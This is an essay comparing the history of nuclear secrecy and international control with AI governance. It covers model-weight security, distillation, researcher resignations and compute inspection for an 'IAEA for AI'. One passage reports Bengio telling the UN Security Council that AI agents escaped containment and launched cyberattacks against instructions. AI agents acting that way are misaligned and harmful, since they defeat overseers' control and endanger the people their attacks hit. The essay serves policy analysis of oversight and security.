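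Shapin quotes Wellerstein as doubting that nuclear secrecy has improved security much, and as saying that ending all of it at once would add no noticeable danger. But when D'Agostino asked whether secrecy had failed, Wellerstein said the best argument for it is that missing information might make a bomb slower or more expensive to build and give diplomats more time. He granted that this could be true, even though the evidence is hard to find. He also understands why officials are reluctant to release any particular fact, since the benefit is usually small and the worst case is very bad.

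But thousands of reasonable decisions like this can leave the public knowing too little to take part. When Americans debated whether to build the hydrogen bomb, officials knew of two good reasons to hesitate that the public did not hear. American coastal cities were more vulnerable to the bomb than Soviet cities were, and building it would slow the production of ordinary atomic bombs while the stockpile was still small.

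### Which parts of AI could anyone keep secret?

Wellerstein has made one direct remark about secrecy in AI, at the end of his 2023 reply to reviewers. He listed AI with virology and cyberwarfare among the fields where people now argue about secrecy, and wrote that nuclear history gives no "simple answers" for them. He did conclude that today's choices will limit later ones, because systems of secrecy "are easier to create than to un-create". In his review of the book, Falcone goes further and warns that AI could end up under a permanent technocracy if the public doesn't engage with it. Wellerstein has not applied his distinction between information, skill and materials to AI, but doing so would give different answers for published research, training methods, model weights and chips.

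Published research is the hardest to control, because nobody can recall it. In January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen said officials had told him "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War" and that they could do the same for AI or the mathematics behind it. Mind Matters quoted his account, which is the only evidence for the claim. If officials did say this, they were right that Congress had put a whole subject under secrecy, but that didn't stop the Soviet Union from working out the physics. A born-secret rule for AI would also bind Americans while researchers elsewhere kept publishing, and a student could break it just by coming up with an idea it covered.

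Narrower controls are more plausible. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices, so a laboratory could hide its code and still publish its safety research. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, focus on data about dangerous pathogens that could be used to train biological AI models. The AEC eventually took a similar approach to laser fusion, when physicists from universities and weapons laboratories wrote a guide that kept some weapons-related details secret but allowed open science.

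Unpublished training methods are partly information and partly skill. A company can choose not to publish a method, but its researchers remember what worked and what failed, and they change jobs. Brueckner's case suggests that they and their old employers won't always be able to tell which ideas belong to whom. Secrecy probably still delays competitors, for the reason Judge Warren gave, since knowing which experiments failed would let them avoid repeating those experiments.

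The nuclear comparison changes most with model weights. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that written information is rarely enough by itself, but he made an exception for computer viruses, whose code "is the final technology". He didn't mention AI, but weights seem to fall under the same exception. They are very expensive to produce, as plutonium was, but a thief can copy them like any other file. The thief would then have a working system, whereas Fuchs could not have given the Soviet Union a working bomb by copying a file. The thief would still need chips to run the model and wouldn't necessarily learn how to train the next one.

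This is the best argument for state-level security at AI laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a five-level security scale devised by researchers at RAND, a research organisation. The lowest level is meant to stop amateur hackers, and the highest the best state intelligence agencies, which may put a thousand people on an operation and spend years on it. Reaching the top level could mean keeping the model weights in guarded buildings with no outside network connection, checking the hardware for tampering, vetting staff and requiring two people to approve any sensitive action. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says these measures would apply only to the small groups working directly with the most advanced models, and only if a project were important enough to need protection from the most capable states.

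Vetting AI researchers would mean losing talent. By one estimate, nearly half of the top researchers are originally from China. Background checks can also take years. Groves had a similar problem with left-wing physicists, and he avoided strict political tests because they would have excluded scientists he needed. The scientists on the Manhattan Project included Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

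Even perfect guards wouldn't protect a model completely once customers could use it. A competitor can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models. Nevo says nobody yet has a reliable way to put a model online and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights.

Delaying theft may still be worthwhile. AI models go out of date quickly, so a thief who succeeds a year late gets something much less valuable, and the owner has had a year to prepare defences or negotiate. But someone has to use that time, and the United States reached no agreement with the Soviet Union in the four years when it had the only atomic bombs. Guarding a model's weights doesn't require hiding what the model can do or how it failed its safety tests, and a government that classified that information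 too would repeat the mistake of the hydrogen bomb debate.

In AI, chips are the closest match to uranium and factories, which Wellerstein thinks matter more than secrets. He has said that export controls on hard-to-make nuclear components do more than secrecy to slow the spread of weapons, and other people apply the same reasoning to advanced chips. Centrifuges are probably a better comparison for chips than bombs are, because they also have ordinary commercial uses. When Britain wanted to develop centrifuges with West Germany and the Netherlands in the 1960s, its agreements on American Restricted Data limited what it could share. Tony Benn, the minister responsible, complained in his diary in 1968 that Britain was "absolutely tied hand and foot" to the Americans.

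## Who should control a dangerous technology?

In the summer of 1945 nobody had settled who would make decisions about nuclear technology, so the US Army made them by default. Over the next year or so, the scientists who had designed the bombs, the president, and diplomats at the new United Nations all tried to take some control from the Army.

### Scientists

In June 1945 the physicist James Franck chaired a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory that argued against dropping the bomb on a Japanese city without first demonstrating it somewhere else. Its members expected an arms race that secrecy wouldn't prevent, so they wanted an international agreement. They doubted that anyone would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning and then proposed to abolish it. The only alternative they saw was dispersing America's big cities and essential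 industries. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report, but he credited its emphasis on not using the bomb to Franck and Leo Szilard, according to the notes to *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*.

Szilard followed it with a petition. The Nuclear Museum counts 69 signatures from Chicago and 67 from Oak Ridge, but neither President Truman nor Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, saw the petition before Hiroshima.

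The Franck Report was more useful after the war, and in January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it to support a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) compared the versions and found that the censors had demanded eight changes. Some removed technical details, such as mentions of thorium, but others had no bearing on security. For example, the censors cut a sentence saying that the way America first revealed its weapons might be of "fateful importance". In 2014 Wellerstein found an original on which someone had inked and typed over another sentence. As far as he could make out, it expressed the scientists' fear that using the bomb early and unannounced might make other countries see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

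The scientists' campaign partly succeeded. According to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), General Groves assumed Congress would pass the May–Johnson Bill, which military lawyers had drafted with help from Vannevar Bush and James Conant. But the scientists were formidable lobbyists. They found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who wanted to make atomic energy his issue, and by the end of 1945 Truman had stopped supporting the May–Johnson Bill. McMahon's alternative put civilians in charge and allowed much more openness.

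In February 1946, Groves leaked the news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. He wasn't very worried about the ring, which had no access to anything he considered important, but the leak badly hurt the campaign against secrecy. In April the senators gave the military an official role in McMahon's bill and added the Restricted Data clause. The scientists got their civilian commission, but much less openness than they wanted.

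Wellerstein is generally sceptical of stories in which a farsighted scientist changes history. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned about advanced AI, was looking for past cases of people trying to avert a danger they had predicted. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked him about Szilard for MIRI. He called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and said there had been no good reason in 1934 to think the chain reaction he proposed would work. He also doubted that Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt made much difference to when the United States got the bomb, since the decisive push came later, from Britain.

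In the same interview, Wellerstein gave Szilard, Bush and Niels Bohr full credit for foreseeing the arms race. Bush warned Truman in September 1945 that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". Their warnings were right but didn't help much. Wellerstein considers Szilard's campaign for self-censorship his most lasting achievement, because it grew into permanent institutions of secrecy. The interview doesn't mention AI, but it suggests that a warning matters most when it leads to an institution.

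AI researchers have issued similar warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly". People had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The following month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, asked safety-minded staff at the leading companies to leave. He addressed his letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

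These researchers can speak publicly with a freedom the Chicago scientists lacked. Coxon's statement reached the public on the day he resigned, whereas the Franck Report took eleven months and was released with several sentences removed. But the atomic scientists had a specific bill to defeat and a senator offering an alternative. The AI researchers' nearest equivalent is a letter of October 2026, in which Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator. The letter also asks for AI security breaches to be made public, according to Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

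It is harder to say whether leaving helps. Bengio writes that he used to believe whatever let him continue the work he loved. This is his best argument, because it gives a reason to distrust the judgement of people who stay. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, careful employees can't do much from inside one company. But their departure doesn't reduce the competition either, and their replacements may worry less about safety.

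The atomic scientists failed as insiders writing memos and did better as lobbyists, which gives Bengio's position some support. But by then they had already built the bomb, and Congress had few other people to ask about it. Benton took a middle course by joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. There he can still apply his expertise to the models, as long as the companies give METR enough access.

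### The president

Truman had far more authority over the bomb than any scientist, but at first he hardly used it. Groves described the president's part in the atomic bombings as "one of noninterference". Truman's one real intervention was to support Stimson in sparing Kyoto, and Wellerstein thinks Truman misunderstood that decision as a choice to bomb a military base instead of a city.

According to Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Truman learned on 8 August 1945, two days after the attack, that Hiroshima was a city. By then the Nagasaki mission was already under way without his knowledge. On 10 August he ordered the atomic bombings to stop and told his cabinet that he was horrified at killing "all those kids". Wellerstein considers the order Truman's first major decision about the bomb made with a true understanding of the facts, and thinks Truman gave it because he feared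 he had lost control.

Truman spent much of the rest of his presidency keeping the bombs away from the armed forces. When military leaders pressed him for access during the Berlin airlift in July 1948, he told them that "this isn't a military weapon" and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. He conceded some control during the Korean War. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) summarises Wellerstein's explanation that Truman let the military hold a small number of bombs as part of an unspoken bargain, which allowed him to dismiss the popular General Douglas MacArthur without losing the military's support. Truman kept sole authority to order the bombs' use.

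Wellerstein concludes that Truman may have been "the most important anti-nuclear president of the twentieth century". Truman also authorised the hydrogen bomb, and Wellerstein does not excuse him from responsibility for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ross admires the book but thinks it should have followed Truman's influence into later presidencies. That later history matters for judging Wellerstein's claim, because once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, American presidents had another strong reason not to use theirs. The case for presidential control also rests on a president who hated the weapon, and nothing guaranteed that the successors who inherited his authority would hate it too.

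Truman could keep the bombs from the generals because the government had built them, owned them and decided where to store them. Companies build and own the leading AI models, run them in data centres and sell access to them. A president could regulate those companies, or try to take them over, but has no comparable stockpile to lock up. Using an atomic bomb also takes one order, which one person can refuse to give. An AI model performs millions of small tasks a day for its customers, so there is no single decision for a president to reserve, except perhaps whether to release the model or let the armed forces use it.

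Truman had the formal power to stop the bombing of Hiroshima, but he misunderstood what the target was without realizing it. The officials around him had no strong reason to check his understanding. A president or chief executive who approves an AI system after a short briefing could easily be in the same position.

### An international authority

Many people in 1945 thought that no single country should control the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) lists seven proposals for international control made between July 1944 and June 1946, beginning with Bohr's. Even some American generals supported the idea.

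The most detailed early plan for international control was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, published in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the plants that could produce material for bombs. It would license countries to do safer work, such as research and power generation, and send inspectors to look for secret mines and plants. No country would have nuclear weapons.

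The Authority would rely mainly on ownership. According to a history from Y-12, a nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, the consultants did not think inspecting and policing national programmes would work. If countries ran their own enrichment plants, an inspector would have to work out whether each plant was making reactor fuel or preparing for a bomb. If only the Authority could run enrichment plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. OSTI's *international control*, part of the US Energy Department's history of the Manhattan Project, describes the Authority as an organisation of scientists and administrators who would develop atomic energy themselves. The consultants insisted that it stay at the forefront of research, because an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new danger.

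The plan depended on uranium being scarce. In 1946 geologists knew of only a few good sources, such as the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. By the 1950s they had found much more uranium, so owning every mine was no longer practical (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026).

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 kept the Authority but added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and Security Council members could not veto these punishments. The United States would also keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it wasn't building any. Oppenheimer and others thought these changes would make the plan fail. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that the United States disarm first and that every country then police itself.

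Neither side had much reason to trust the other. In July 1946, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of the world's press. The Soviet Union was secretly working on a bomb and started its first reactor on Christmas Day. American negotiators had hoped that access to nuclear secrets would persuade the Soviets to sign, but they did not know that Soviet spies had already stolen many of those secrets. Inspections would also have required Stalin to open up his closed society. Wellerstein doubts that the United States could have won domestic approval for the plan even if the Soviets had accepted it.

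People who regret the outcome often blame Baruch. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. Ross counts Baruch's appointment among Truman's missteps. In *Liminal 1946*, however, Wellerstein called many of Baruch's changes "pretty astute", because later treaties ran into the same problems of inspection and violations. Baruch may have been a poor choice of negotiator and still have asked the right questions. The Soviet bomb programme was already under way, and dropping his conditions probably wouldn't have stopped it.

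The IAEA came out of a more modest proposal by President Eisenhower in 1953. Countries keep their own mines and enrichment plants, and the agency's inspectors check that nobody is diverting material to weapons, which is close to the method the consultants had rejected in 1946. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs while other members accepted inspections. The wider programme of sharing peaceful nuclear technology also had drawbacks, since India and Pakistan both received help and later built weapons.

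### How can inspectors check something they aren't allowed to see?

An inspector who confirms that a country is dismantling a real warhead may learn how to build one. In *Secrecy and verification in nuclear disarmament*, a chapter for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Wellerstein (2022) considers how a country could give up its weapons without revealing their designs. He had in mind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has signed.

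Governments have often verified agreements while protecting secrets by choosing carefully what to check. In the arms treaties of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles by satellite and promised not to hide them. This gave only a broad picture, but neither country had to let foreign inspectors into its bases. The IAEA does send inspectors into nuclear facilities, and since 1961 its rules have forbidden them to reveal industrial secrets they learn there. The agency accepts that countries and companies will have secrets, but it does not accept secrecy as a reason to refuse inspection.

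Researchers have also worked on "zero-knowledge" checks, which confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing anything about its design. For example, a device might compare the object with a warhead known to be genuine and show only whether the two match. Wellerstein finds these methods interesting but sets them aside because they suit countries that plan to keep some weapons and expect each other to cheat. If a country is giving up all of its weapons, he thinks it matters more to account for its plutonium and enriched uranium and to dismantle its missiles and bombers. Neither task requires inspectors to know how a warhead works.

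Wellerstein doesn't claim that this removes the problem. A government that says something must stay secret can't fully explain why without revealing it, and no neutral judge knows all the secrets. South Africa destroyed many of its weapons documents when it disarmed in the early 1990s, though it kept some records as evidence. A sceptic could say that nobody ever completely verified its disarmament, but other countries accepted it, partly on trust.

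Ritchie (2022), in *Constructing verification*, another chapter of the UNIDIR volume, goes further, arguing that experts demand near-perfect inspection because they imagine a country hiding a few bombs and then threatening everyone else. In his view, a country that had really decided to disarm would value its bombs less, so inspectors could rely more on cooperation. His argument is a little circular, as he admits, but it explains why South Africa's case was manageable.

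### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment and, against instructions, launched cyberattacks. He said the companies admitted the risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The scientists' letter calling for an international regulator followed within weeks. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, asked Summerscales, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?"

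Such a regulator would need something to inspect, and the usual candidate is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, housed in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, record who owns them and ask about any large cluster. Wellerstein has not proposed this for AI, but it resembles the approach he favours for nuclear material, because inspectors wouldn't need to see anyone's model weights.

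But an inspector learns less from counting chips than from counting uranium. Measuring a uranium sample's enrichment distinguishes weapons-grade material from reactor fuel, whereas a chip that has helped train a forbidden model looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions. The inspector would therefore need some record of what the chips had been doing, which would come much closer to revealing a company's secrets. Zero-knowledge checks, which Wellerstein could set aside for nuclear disarmament, would probably be more important for AI.

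Limits on compute would also go out of date. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly dangerous models each year. The IAEA has a mild version of this problem. Wellerstein points out that its rules can exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium from certain safeguards, although the Soviet Union apparently got a yield of more than a kiloton from 0.8 kilograms in 1953. But physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI, and there is no agreed definition of the model inspectors would be trying to prevent.

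The most serious difference is probably that AI models can be copied. A country needs roughly ten times as much plutonium for ten bombs as for one. But a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. Compute monitoring is therefore most useful before anyone has trained the model. After that, inspectors could account for every large cluster in the world and still miss a stolen copy running on a small one.

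Ritchie's hope for cooperation doesn't easily apply to AI either. He writes about countries that have stopped wanting nuclear weapons, whereas governments and companies want very capable AI for medicine, profit and war. Any AI agreement in the near future would probably be between rivals who expect each other to cheat, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

People who still draw lessons from the nuclear case mostly look to its politics. Two of their lessons don't depend on chips behaving like uranium. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes a summary in which Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical plans can win broad support when people fear a technology enough, though the support may be "tenuous and cynical". Lewis concludes that preventing a runaway arms race takes a large coalition acting in good faith.

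The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants thought a regulator needs its own leading researchers, and this seems at least as true of AI, which changes faster than nuclear technology did. Their larger idea was an international body that alone could do the most dangerous work. For AI, this would also make inspection easier, since any other large training project would be a violation. But the proposal failed even when only one country had atomic bombs, and only a handful of them. Companies in both the United States and China now train advanced models, and they would have to hand that work over to the international body.

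A weaker agency could start with the October letter's request to publish security breaches. No one would have to count chips or agree on a limit, but companies would still have to report honestly, and some inspectors would need the right to check.
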